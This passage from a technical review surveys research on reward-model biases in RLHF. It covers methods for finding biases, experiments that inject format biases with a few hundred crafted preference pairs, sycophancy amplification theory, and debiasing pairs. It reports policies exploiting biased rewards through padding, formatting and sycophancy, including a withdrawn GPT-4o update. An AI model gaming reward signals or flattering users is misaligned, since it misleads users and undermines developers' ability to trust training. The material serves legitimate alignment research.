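The judge limits which biases the search can find. If the reward model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both favor a feature that people dislike, J(A) is above 0.5 and the feature fails validation. This is a realistic concern for sycophancy, because Bharadwaj and colleagues found that all three LLM judges they tested, which were from an earlier generation, chose the sycophantic answer far more often than people did. The manual check came after the judge's filter, so it could remove false alarms but not recover a bias that the judge shared. In effect, the search finds disagreements between two models, and Wang and colleagues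 point out that the same procedure would work for any two models, even if neither was clearly better.

To estimate how often the proposal step overlooks a bias, the researchers planted biases. They chose three features that a simple text pattern can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and lists. They used one reward model as both the reward model and the judge, adding a fixed bonus for the feature to its scores in the first role and subtracting the bonus in the second. They also added random noise to both scores to imitate the influence of everything else in an answer.

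The proposal step often named the planted feature even when noise almost hid the bonus. If the scores carried hardly any information about the feature, the language model must have proposed it partly because openings and lists are obvious things to mention, so it might do worse with a feature that is harder to notice. Wang and colleagues also infer that the proposals do not depend strictly on what separates high scores from low ones.

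How often the feature occurred mattered more, and the proposal step did best when many of the sampled answers had the feature and many did not. Each detection rate comes from only ten trials, so an observed rate of 50% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%. The pattern is still plausible, since a language model cannot notice a feature that none of the answers contain. Mutation can find such features. Five of the 17 candidates, including triple spacing and "Hope this helps!", appeared in 0.0% of the sampled answers.

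A direct test of mutation compared three searches that each examined 320 features per topic. One used the five rounds of selection described above and one used three rounds with eight variations per feature. The flat search generated all 320 features at the start and selected once. To compare the results, the researchers added up the reward differences of the features found, with a discount for similarity:

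score = Σ R(A_i) · (1 − greatest similarity of A_i to any stronger feature)

The discount keeps a search from getting extra credit for rewording the same bias. The five-round search did best and the flat search did worst, but the researchers ran each configuration only once, and only six topics produced features that passed validation. Sampling and mutation involve many random choices, so a second run could change the order. The ancestry of triple spacing is probably better evidence than this comparison that mutation helps.

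Wang and colleagues found no biases on 13 of the 20 topics, but Skywork-V2-8B may still have some there. They studied one family of reward models and wrote the list of topics themselves, and they expect there are more biases to find.

### Training a model to explain the scores

The evolutionary search starts over for every topic and needs thousands of rewrites. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model, the explainer, to suggest features from a single pair of responses. Given a prompt, a higher-reward response and a lower-reward response, the explainer outputs a short list of behaviors that might account for the difference, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it."

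In the first of two training stages, GPT-4o wrote explanations for about 4,800 response pairs, and the explainer learned to imitate them. These explanations only had to sound plausible, because GPT-4o had no way to test them.

In the second stage, the explainer generated several explanations for each of 4,000 other pairs, and He and colleagues tested them against the reward model in both directions. GPT-5.4 mini added the behavior to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its reward, and removed the behavior from the higher-scoring response, which should lower it. For each pair, the explanations that passed both tests formed the chosen set M⁺, and an equal number of the others formed the rejected set M⁻. The explainer then learned from these sets through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model:

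loss = −log σ(β[log(π(M⁺)/π_ref(M⁺)) − log(π(M⁻)/π_ref(M⁻))])

This is the Bradley-Terry loss from reward-model training, but it replaces the reward with the scaled log-ratio of an explanation's probabilities under the explainer being trained (π) and the first-stage explainer (π_ref). The loss falls as the explainer gives more probability to explanations that passed.

To evaluate the result, the researchers took 300 new response pairs for each reward model, with three explanations per pair. They repeated the experiment with three language models as the explainer. The table gives the share of explanations that passed in both directions.

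| Reward model | GPT-4o | Explainer before DPO | Explainer after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 35.6% | 31.8–33.0% | 44.4–48.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 35.0% | 25.5–27.7% | 38.0–41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38.1% | 35.9–39.9% | 42.9–45.3% |

Before DPO, the explainer was mostly worse than GPT-4o, whose explanations it had imitated, but every version was better than GPT-4o after DPO. Across three training seeds on RM-Mistral-7B, the average advantage over GPT-4o was 6.3 percentage points, and all three confidence intervals excluded zero. The smallest explainer, with 4 billion parameters, did about as well as the largest, with 12 billion.

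In the final results, more than half of the explanations still failed at least one test, even though a change of any size in the right direction counted as a pass. If irrelevant edits moved each reward up or down at random, a quarter of the explanations would pass both tests.

He and colleagues also asked a language model which of the two responses an explanation fitted better. For the 4-billion-parameter explainer and the FsfairX model, it picked the higher-scoring response 91.6% of the time, compared with 73.6% before DPO. An explanation can pass this test by describing any real difference between the responses, even one that doesn't affect the reward. The same explainer passed both rewriting tests only 48.4% of the time, so many of its explanations described the responses accurately but were not shown to be right about the reward.

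Passing both tests is not conclusive either, because the edit may change more than the behavior being tested. In one example, the question was "Why can cattle fly?" and the original answer contradicted itself on whether cattle have wings. To test the effect of answering directly before giving context, the rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the beginning, and the reward rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But the addition also gave a confused answer a clear and correct statement that it had lacked. This happened even though language models rated the quality of the rewrites above 9 out of 10 on average.

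### Six candidate biases from 50 pairs

Most behaviors that raise a reward are not faults. For example, He and colleagues grouped the explanations for 100 response pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B into 15 general preferences, including correcting false premises and giving concrete examples. To isolate possible biases, they sampled 50 pairs and kept an explanation only if it passed both rewriting tests and came from a pair on which the reward model disagreed with the human label. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the remaining explanations, which left six descriptions.

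They illustrate the six with a question about a model whose accuracy was 68% and should be 70% after an update, give or take 2 points. The plain answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

- **Verbosity padding:** a second sentence repeats the same estimate in other words.
- **Polished prestige style:** the user "may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%".
- **Contextual mirroring:** the answer first repeats the earlier figure of 68%.
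- **Scope broadening:** the answer adds that precision and recall are also worth considering.
- **Assertive decisiveness:** "should expect" replaces "can expect".
- **Quantified uncertainty:** the answer claims "roughly 80–90% confidence", a figure with no basis in the question.

Some of these are more specific than "length" or "confidence", which helps when writing training pairs, as He and colleagues went on to do. It is hard to tell how much the explainer discovered, because the prompt for its first training stage named possible shortcuts, including unnecessary length, redundancy, prestige language and confidence. Some of its training pairs also came from data sets built around known biases, such as the one by Bharadwaj and colleagues. Verbosity padding, prestige style and assertive decisiveness are close to the shortcuts named in the prompt, so contextual mirroring and scope broadening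 are better candidates for discoveries.

The filter on human labels has problems too, though it looks like an improvement over an LLM judge. People disagree often enough that some of the labels will be wrong, and a reward model can also make a mistake for reasons unrelated to the behavior in question. UltraFeedback, the main data set in these experiments, contains ratings by AI models. If the 50 pairs were drawn from it, the preferences treated as human came from an AI judge.

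The sample is also small. If RM-Mistral-7B disagreed with the labels on a quarter of the pairs, the six descriptions would come from about a dozen examples. Each explanation passed its tests on the pair that produced it, which doesn't show that the preference holds across prompts. The list of 15 general preferences, for example, includes one for plain answers without digressions and another for answers that expand beyond the immediate question. Both may be true of particular pairs, but they can't both describe what the reward model does in general. Wang and colleagues tested each feature on many new prompts, and the six descriptions need a similar test, preferably with human votes, before anyone treats them as established biases.

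### Searching the preference data

A developer can also look for possible biases before training a reward model, by checking which features distinguish chosen from rejected responses. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks a long list of numbers into a few recognizable parts.

The researchers first convert each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct this difference from a dictionary of 32 features, of which only about four may be active for any one pair. Because so few can be active at once, each feature tends to capture one kind of difference, such as the use of emojis. A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a description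 of the feature. The researchers keep the description only if it predicts the feature's activity on other pairs.

The last step relates each feature to the labels:

P(response A is chosen) = σ(α + β_j·z_j + γ·ℓ)

Here z_j is the activity of feature j, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. The coefficient β_j measures how strongly the feature is associated with being chosen, controlling for length. It is different from the β that controls the KL penalty.

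The results differ sharply between data sets. In votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), responses that refused the request were 31 percentage points less likely to win, and those with Markdown formatting were 19 points more likely. In HH-RLHF, an older collection of human preferences published by Anthropic, answers to violent or illegal requests were 14 points less likely to win. Reddit users favored informal language. Few developers would have thought to check for the bias found in a data set called Community Alignment, where answers that emphasized sustainability were 34 points less likely to win.

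With about four active features per pair, the method recovered on average 67% of a full reward model's advantage over guessing. When annotators explained their choices, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive ones. The remaining third of the advantage could still contain biases. The embeddings probably contain little information about whether an answer is correct, so Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively right answers.

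The researchers stress that these features are correlations. The 19-point advantage for Markdown in LMArena doesn't establish that people voted for answers because of the formatting, or that a reward model trained on the votes would score Markdown too highly. There is better evidence that the refusal feature affected the model trained on the data. When Movva and colleagues relabeled the harmful examples that this feature had picked out, safety results on RewardBench 2 improved by 37% with no loss of general performance.

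*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for simpler patterns and checks them more strictly. A language model writes each suspected pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for whether a text has more than a certain number of list items. The code runs on every example, so no language model has to judge whether the feature is present. A statistical test on one part of the data selects patterns associated with a particular label, and these must also pass the same test on the other part. Finally, a language model edits the pattern out of some examples to test whether a trained classifier's predictions change.

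The final step matters because a model may not use every pattern in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava selected ten patterns in a data set on logical inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The classifier BERT relied on nine of them. RoBERTa, a similar classifier with more extensive pretraining, relied on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of a "contradiction" label by about ten, but neither classifier relied on it. On film reviews, none of the patterns the researchers could test had a significant effect.

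For reward models, *UNMASK* covers only the first half of this procedure. Ravuru and Srivastava searched RewardBench 2 for patterns that separate better from worse responses, but they didn't test any reward model. They describe the results as known reward-model biases, which overstates what they found. In the safety questions, for instance, apologetic refusals multiplied the odds of one label by 161. A refusal is often the right answer to a dangerous request, so a reward model that learned this pattern might be scoring responses correctly.

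The need for executable code also limits the search. A short expression can detect headings, length or triple spaces, but not flattery or a false detail. And no search of a data set can find a feature that is absent from it. If triple spaces never occur in the preference data, for example, only a test that adds them to a response will expose the bias.

### Searching inside the network

Sparse autoencoders can also break down a reward model's internal activity into the features it computes on the way to a score. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) applied them to six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF. Each layer yielded about 32,000 features. They used a fast approximation to pick the 300 that seemed to affect the reward most, then switched these off one at a time and measured how the reward changed.

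Several of the features with large effects were superficial. One activated on "No problem!" after a "Thank you", and adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward. Adding an admission that the user was right and the model wrong also raised the reward on simple factual questions. Switching off the relevant features lowered these rewards but usually not to that of the plain answer, so the features explain only part of the effect. The search covered only the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest reward differences.

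A reader of the post asked whether the autoencoders were needed, since developers could read high-scoring responses, notice that many say "thank you", and test the phrase by adding it to other responses. Riggs replied that internal features can also show what else an edit changed. For example, someone who shortens a response to test for length bias might accidentally remove the final punctuation, and the punctuation feature would change. This could help with the main weakness of paired rewrites, although the post doesn't try it on a large scale.

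Later work has built the autoencoder into the reward model. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), GPT-4o describes the features from examples that activate them, and the researchers sort the features by whether their activity rises or falls with human preference. One feature responds to structured calculations and programming, another to privacy and responsible communication. The sorting relies on correlation, so a positive feature could merely accompany good answers. Wang and colleagues also searched for undesirable internal features that raise the reward. This was less successful than their search through text, but they consider the approach worth further study.

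Riggs and Brinkmann's model also strongly penalized web addresses. An invented address scored lower than an unrelated fact about Paris, and several features responded to fragments such as "https" and ".com". Another reader counted how often "https://" appeared in the training data. It occurred only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the chosen response in 199, so a model that penalized every web address would have scored the chosen response higher in 83% of these pairs.

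## How preference data teaches a reward model its biases

Most imbalances in preference data are much milder than the one for web addresses in HH-RLHF, which is large enough to bias almost any reward model. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted how often the longer response won in three open data sets, then trained a reward model on each.

| Data set | Source of the labels | Longer response chosen | Correlation of reward with length | Reward model's accuracy |
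|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 55.7% | 0.72 | 61.5% |
| Stack | Upvotes on technical answers | 59.6% | 0.55 | 70% |
| RLCD | Prompts that asked a language model for a good or a bad answer | 63.1% | 0.67 | 80% |

Each correlation is an average over sets of eight answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts can't explain it. Longer answers to the same prompt may still be better, but the correlations are surprisingly high for labels that favor length so weakly. The size of the imbalance doesn't predict the correlations, since WebGPT has the smallest imbalance but the highest correlation.

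### From a small majority to a firm preference

Reward models become biased partly because they turn a tendency in the preference data into a fixed score advantage. Suppose a reward model can detect only which of two responses is longer, and the longer one won 59.6% of the training pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model gives the longer response a 0.596 probability of winning, which takes a score lead of log(0.596/0.404) = 0.39. That probability is correct, but the longer response gets the same lead in every pair, so the model always ranks it first. Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking. In reinforcement learning with β = 0.2, a lead of 0.39 multiplies the ratio of longer to shorter responses by about seven.

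A real reward model also responds to content, and length matters most where content gives no clear lead, which seems to happen often. Singhal and colleagues recorded the score difference between the chosen and rejected responses in each training pair over several epochs (passes through the data). For most pairs it stayed near zero, which suggests that the model learned little from them. In pairs with a large difference, the longer response usually got the higher score when the model was right, and nearly always when it was wrong. The researchers infer that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer response is the preferred one, may dominate training. This would explain the WebGPT result, because a model with only 61.5% accuracy has learned little else that predicts preferences. It would also explain why evening out the lengths in RLCD hardly lowered the correlation there.

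### The same features under controlled conditions

To find the source of the five biases they studied, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data, on which all four of their reward models had been trained. When only one response in a pair was structured, the labels favored it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the labels favored it 54.4% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then compared people and reward models on the controlled pairs described earlier. For each pair, they computed the difference in the feature between the two responses and correlated it with the choice. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for human choices. If every pair differed by the same amount and the order was random, a correlation of r would mean that the version with more of the feature wins (1 + r)/2 of the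 time, which gives 68% for the reward model and 44% for people. They describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations and ignores their opposite signs, which matter more.

Jargon illustrates how this can happen. Labelers chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time in the training data, but people chose it only 20.9% of the time in the controlled pairs. A plausible reason is that the training responses with jargon were often better in other ways, such as having more expert detail, and labelers chose them despite the jargon. The reward models scored the response with jargon higher in 47.5% of the controlled pairs, which is closer to the rate in the training data than to people's rate on the same pairs.

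But amplification isn't always an error. The 65.5% majority for structure became an 89.5% preference in the reward models, but people preferred the structured version of the controlled pairs about as often as the models did. The average of +0.36 therefore includes one strong preference that people share.

The four reward models learned from the same collection, so this analysis can't establish that the imbalances caused the biases. Establishing that would require changing the data and training again.

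### Injecting a bias on purpose

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied how preference data teaches reward models a bias toward bold type and lists. They started from 71,600 preference pairs in UltraFeedback and deleted every pair containing the format under study to get a clean baseline. They then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen response had the format and the rejected response was the same text without it. They trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on each mixture and tested them on 200 new pairs that differed only in format.

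| Pairs added | Share of the data | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| About 100 | 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| About 250 | 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| About 500 | 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| About 1,000 | 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

Each row shows separate reward models for bold and for lists. With 200 test pairs, the margin of error is up to 7 points either way, so the first change for bold could be noise. About 100 training pairs raised the preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%, which is too large a change to be noise. Ten times as many pairs added only another 8 points.

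The design helps explain why so few pairs were enough. The two responses in each added pair differed only in format, so the reward model could lower its loss on that pair only by scoring the format. Because the researchers had deleted all other examples of the format, nothing in the remaining data contradicted the new pairs. In an ordinary data set, where lists appear in both chosen and rejected responses, 100 pairs would probably have less effect.

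Zhang and colleagues also optimized policies against these reward models. In best-of-n sampling with the reward model biased towards both bold type and lists, the share of answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. They also trained a policy that initially used bold type rarely, comparing one round of DPO on the policy's own responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest, three rounds of DPO on fresh responses, and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

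| Policy | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

The two versions of DPO used the same number of reward-model queries, so fresh responses made the bias much easier to exploit. It is less clear how much of the increase came from the injected pairs. In a separate experiment with another starting policy, even the reward model without injected pairs increased both formats. Other researchers had trained a policy from the same starting point, using an ordinary reward model and several rounds of DPO. It used bold type in 41.5% of its answers, more than any of the policies trained on a deliberate bias.

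These figures also don't prove that the answers got no better. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 10.2% to 33.1% over the three rounds of DPO. Some of that gain may be real improvement, but the judge may also have been rewarding the same format. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo pairs that were identical except for bold type, it preferred the bold version in 80% of them and the plain version in 1%, and called the rest ties.

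### A theory of spurious weights

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, use a simplified model to work out when a feature like length acquires weight. They divide the features of a response into causal ones, which determine how good it is, and spurious ones, which only go together with the labels. The analysis makes three main assumptions:

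- **Invariance:** changing a spurious feature while the causal features stay fixed doesn't change people's preferences.
- **Linearity:** the score is a weighted sum of the features.
- **Small differences:** the scores of the two responses are close enough that a straight line approximates the logistic curve.

Moya and colleagues study DPO, but under these assumptions its loss has the same form as the loss of a reward model that adds up weighted features. Take one causal feature, quality (q), and one spurious feature, length (ℓ), and subtract the rejected response's values from the chosen response's. Let m_q and m_ℓ be the averages of these differences. Let s_qq and s_ℓℓ be the averages of their squares, and s_qℓ the average of their product. The weight that training gives to length is then

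w_ℓ = 2(s_qq · m_ℓ − s_qℓ · m_q) / (s_qq · s_ℓℓ − s_qℓ²)

The first term in the numerator is the mean bias, which appears whenever chosen responses are longer on average. If s_qℓ is zero, the formula reduces to 2m_ℓ/s_ℓℓ. In the earlier example, if the length difference counts as 1 when the longer response wins and −1 when it loses, a win rate of 59.6% gives m_ℓ = 0.192 and s_ℓℓ = 1. The weight is then 0.38, almost the same as the exact lead of 0.39.

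Moya and colleagues call the second term correlation leakage. Because quality and length vary together, the reward model places some of the weight that belongs to quality on length, even if chosen responses are not longer than rejected ones on average. This effect can reward or penalize length. When m_ℓ is zero and s_qℓ is positive, it penalizes length.

The theorem establishes only that the weight on length is "generically" nonzero. An important exception occurs when the labels depend on quality alone, through the Bradley-Terry formula, and the reward model can measure quality perfectly. Length then adds no information about the label, so the two terms cancel and the best weight on length is zero, however strongly quality and length are correlated. A length bias therefore needs a cause besides this correlation. The dataset's creators may have produced the chosen and rejected responses in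 different ways, as in RLCD. The reward model may measure quality poorly and use length as a substitute, which is plausible given the many near-zero score differences in Singhal and colleagues' experiment. Or the annotators may reward length, which would make the invariance assumption false.

More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. Moya and colleagues split the error after training into a part that comes from having too few pairs and a part that comes from a change in how the features relate to each other. More pairs shrink the first part but not the second, because the model only learns the same imbalance more precisely. The second part does harm only if that relationship changes. Optimizing a policy is likely to change it, because a policy can add length without adding quality.

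They tested this on artificial choices between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Lobby size, number of employees and three other irrelevant attributes were correlated with the better hotel during training. A language model trained with DPO picked the better hotel in 92.3% of pairs while this correlation held. Its accuracy fell to 74.0% when the researchers removed the correlation and to 64.2% when they reversed it. They propose adding tie pairs as a remedy. Because the researchers decided which attributes mattered, the test separates causal from spurious features, which is rarely possible with real responses. They say that natural preference data still needs testing.

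### When people reward the fault

Sycophancy doesn't fit this theory well, since annotators may prefer an answer because it agrees with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided the first substantial evidence of this. In existing human preference data, a response was more likely to win if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a convincingly written sycophantic response above a correct one, and optimizing against the reward models sometimes made answers less truthful.

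In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, people chose the more agreeable version only about half the time, so these findings don't mean that people prefer flattery in general. But even a modest preference can be enough to bias a reward model, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they compare responses that endorse the belief with responses that correct it. If P is the probability that labelers prefer a given endorsing response to a given correcting one, the bias in the labels is the average of log(P/(1 − P)) over such pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the labels, the reward model scores endorsement higher on average exactly when this number is positive.

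Counting the pairs in which labelers lean towards endorsement can therefore mispredict which kind of response the reward model learns to favor. Suppose labelers prefer the endorsing response with 55% probability in nine of ten pairs and with 5% probability in the tenth. The average log-odds are then (9 × 0.20 − 2.94)/10 = −0.11, so the reward model learns to favor correction.

The second step is optimization. If a share p of the original policy's responses endorse the false belief, the optimal policy changes that share by

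p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / (pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀)

where M₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over endorsing responses and M₀ the same average over correcting ones. If M₁ is twice M₀, a policy that endorses the belief 20% of the time will do so 33% of the time, while one that does so 1% of the time will reach only 2%. A policy that rarely yields to the user thus offers little for optimization to amplify. Because of the exponential, a few endorsing responses with very high rewards can also raise M₁ above M₀ when the average reward favors correction.

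To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or a user's objection to a correct answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The responses weren't rewrites of one another, so the two sets may have differed in more than agreement. The experiment measured reward models, not labelers, so the evidence linking human bias to reward comes from the theory and from Sharma and colleagues' data.

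Preference labels may not be the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training but present in every post-trained checkpoint. However, post-training includes fine-tuning on example answers as well as training on preferences, and the study found a second sycophantic behavior with a different origin.

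Shapira and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because that person may share the mistake in the prompt. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025 is consistent with this, because the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings behind the new reward signal normally come from the person who asked the question. We can't isolate the effect of the ratings, since OpenAI made several changes at once. But the case does suggest that user approval is a poor check on a model trained for user approval, which would explain why the trials with users had looked good.

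### What better labels can correct

Better labels can help with a bias that people don't share when they judge carefully. Length and jargon are examples, since people chose the longer or more technical version of a controlled pair much less often than the reward models did. More specific instructions may also help. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated truthfulness, helpfulness and two other qualities separately, and the chosen responses are 13% longer than the rejected ones. In the AlpacaEval data, where GPT-4 gave one overall preference, they are 36% longer. Zhang and colleagues think the separate ratings may explain the difference, although the responses also came from different models.

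Relabeling won't correct a bias where the labels are already right. If the answer with more jargon was the better one, a careful annotator will choose it again, and the reward model will still train on a pair in which the preferred answer has more jargon. Correcting the bias requires new pairs in which jargon and quality are uncorrelated. A feature that never occurs in the data, such as triple spacing, also requires new pairs.

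The annotators' judgement limits all of these corrections. A reader of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about Moya and colleagues' paper, distinguished what looks good at a glance, what looks good after careful study and what is good. The reply acknowledged that tie pairs can reduce the weight a model gives to what looks good at a glance, but can't take it beyond what looks good after careful study.

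Sycophancy often has to be judged against a standard other than the annotators' choice. On factual questions, that standard can be the correct answer, as in Fein and colleagues' audit. Ratings from people who didn't write the prompt might remove some of the bias, but not the part that comes from liking a supportive tone. Matters of opinion have no correct answer, so a developer has to decide how much agreement is appropriate and write that down as a rule. There is little research to guide that decision because, as Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, studies of sycophancy don't evaluate how people perceive it. Shapira and colleagues see their results as an argument for feedback from explicit rules or from other models. Using other models without such rules is risky, since the LLM judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test chose sycophantic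 responses more often than people did.

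## Training pairs in which the biased response loses

Developers can fairly easily edit existing pairs to make ones in which the rejected response uses jargon. They take a pair whose rejected response is plainly written, rewrite that response with jargon and keep the label. A reward model that scores jargon too highly may rank the edited pair wrongly, and training on the pair reduces this bias.

### The recipe

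1. **Choose a bias.** The description has to be specific enough to become a rewriting instruction. Ideally, the developer has also established that the reward model favors the feature more than people do.
2. **Take an ordinary pair** from the preference data in which neither response has the feature.
3. **Rewrite the rejected response** so that it has the feature and otherwise stays the same. The chosen response stays as it is.
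4. **Check the result.** The rewritten response must have the feature, and the chosen response must still be better.
5. **Mix** the new pairs with ordinary ones, so that the reward model keeps what it has already learned.
6. **Fine-tune** the reward model on the mixture with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

The rewritten pair is a debiasing pair, which means a preference pair constructed to stop a reward model from rewarding a particular feature.

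In the exercise example, the specific answer scored 2.0 and the thin one 1.2, and the loss was 0.37. A rewrite of the thin answer with jargon might be "Physical activity confers systemic benefits and elevates subjective well-being", which contains no more information. If the bias toward jargon is worth 1.5, the rejected response now scores 2.7:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(2.0 − 2.7) = 0.33

loss = −log σ(−0.7) = 1.10

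The loss has tripled. Each pair pushes the score difference in proportion to 1 − P, which has risen from 0.31 to 0.67. Training can reduce the loss by raising the score for specific content, which the original pair already encouraged, or by lowering it for jargon, which only the new pair encourages.

### Why training can overshoot

Let b be the reward model's bonus for jargon, which starts at 1.5. The loss on the new pair is

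loss = −log σ(0.8 − b)

| Bonus for jargon (b) | Probability of the correct choice (P) | Loss | Remaining push (1 − P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| −1.0 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| −2.0 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The loss keeps falling as b falls, even below zero. At zero, the unearned bonus is gone, but the pair's gradient is still almost half its original size. Because the feature is always in the losing response, penalizing it always lowers the loss.

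The developer can stop training early, or ordinary pairs in which the feature wins can push back. Suppose that people don't care about jargon, so the correct bonus is zero. For each debiasing pair, add one ordinary pair whose responses differ only in jargon, and let the labels favor the version with jargon 55% of the time. If training can change only b, the average loss is lowest where

σ(b − 0.8) + σ(b) = 0.55

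which gives b ≈ −0.6. The reward model has gone from rewarding jargon to penalizing it. Keeping the bonus at zero would take about six of these ordinary pairs for every debiasing pair. Many ordinary pairs provide no counterweight at all, because both responses have the feature or neither does.

A penalty is an overcorrection only if it is harsher than the one people apply. People chose the version with jargon in 20.9% of the controlled pairs described earlier, or log-odds of about −1.3, so a penalty of 0.6 would be too mild. Any penalty on lists would be wrong, because people usually preferred them.

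### Five biases corrected one at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried the recipe on their four reward models and five features. They labeled the responses in the Skywork data for each feature, picked pairs in which neither response had the feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. The paper doesn't explain how they selected pairs for length, where its rule counts the longer response of any pair as biased. They made 1,000 pairs each for length and vagueness, 750 each for structure and jargon, and 500 for sycophancy. For structure and jargon, they added 250 examples from Chatbot Arena in which the feature occurred about as often as in the original data. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

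Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The results differ a great deal between features:

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration | Too much credit: change in pairs per 100 | Too little credit: change in pairs per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
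| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 | −26 | +4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 | −21 | +4 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 | −9 | +6 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 | −2 | +6 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 | −3 | +7 |

The last two columns follow from the changes in skew and miscalibration. "Too much credit" means that the reward model prefers the version with more of the feature and people don't, and "too little credit" means the reverse. For length, the correction brought the rate at which reward models prefer the longer version much closer to the human rate, but it barely increased their agreement with people on individual pairs. It removed about nine disagreements per 100 pairs but created about six by also lowering the scores of longer versions that people liked.

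Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both rises to overcorrection. The reward models' skew had matched people's for structure and had been slightly below it for sycophancy, so lowering it could only move it away from people's. The researchers could have ruled out both features in step 1 using measurements they had already made. A developer who thinks that people accept too much flattery might still want a lower skew for sycophancy, but miscalibration is measured against human votes, so the change counts as harm.

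Both rises are within the margin of error, as is the improvement for length. The margins may be too wide, since the researchers calculated them as if the scores before and after fine-tuning came from different pairs. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clear from these figures.

The paper doesn't describe any check that the chosen response was still better after the rewrite. This matters most for structure, because if a list improves an answer, adding one to the rejected response may make it better than the chosen one, and the label would then be wrong.

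Correcting several biases together worked about as well. Training on 500 pairs for each of length, jargon and vagueness reduced skew to 45.2% for length, just over 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness. The human rates were 33.7% for length and 20.9% for jargon. Miscalibration fell by 3.6 points for length, 15.1 for jargon and 17.9 for vagueness, while the average RewardBench score dropped by about 0.9%.

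### Adding a filter

He and colleagues built debiasing pairs for the biases their explainer had suggested. For each bias, they drew 500 pairs from the Skywork data and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response. A separate GPT-4o call then compared the rewritten response with the chosen one, in random order, and judged which was better in substance and whether each showed the bias. The researchers kept a pair only if the chosen response was better and the rewritten one alone showed the bias. After they applied this filter and a length limit, 811 pairs remained for FsfairX-LLaMA3, 775 for RM-Mistral-7B and 528 for Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B.

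With six biases, RM-Mistral-7B would have started from 3,000 pairs, so about three-quarters of them were dropped. The paper doesn't break down the reasons. Some chosen responses probably had the feature already, since polish and padding are common. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o shares some of the biases. If it favors padding, it will rate the padded response higher, and the filter will discard the pairs in which the bias is most persuasive.

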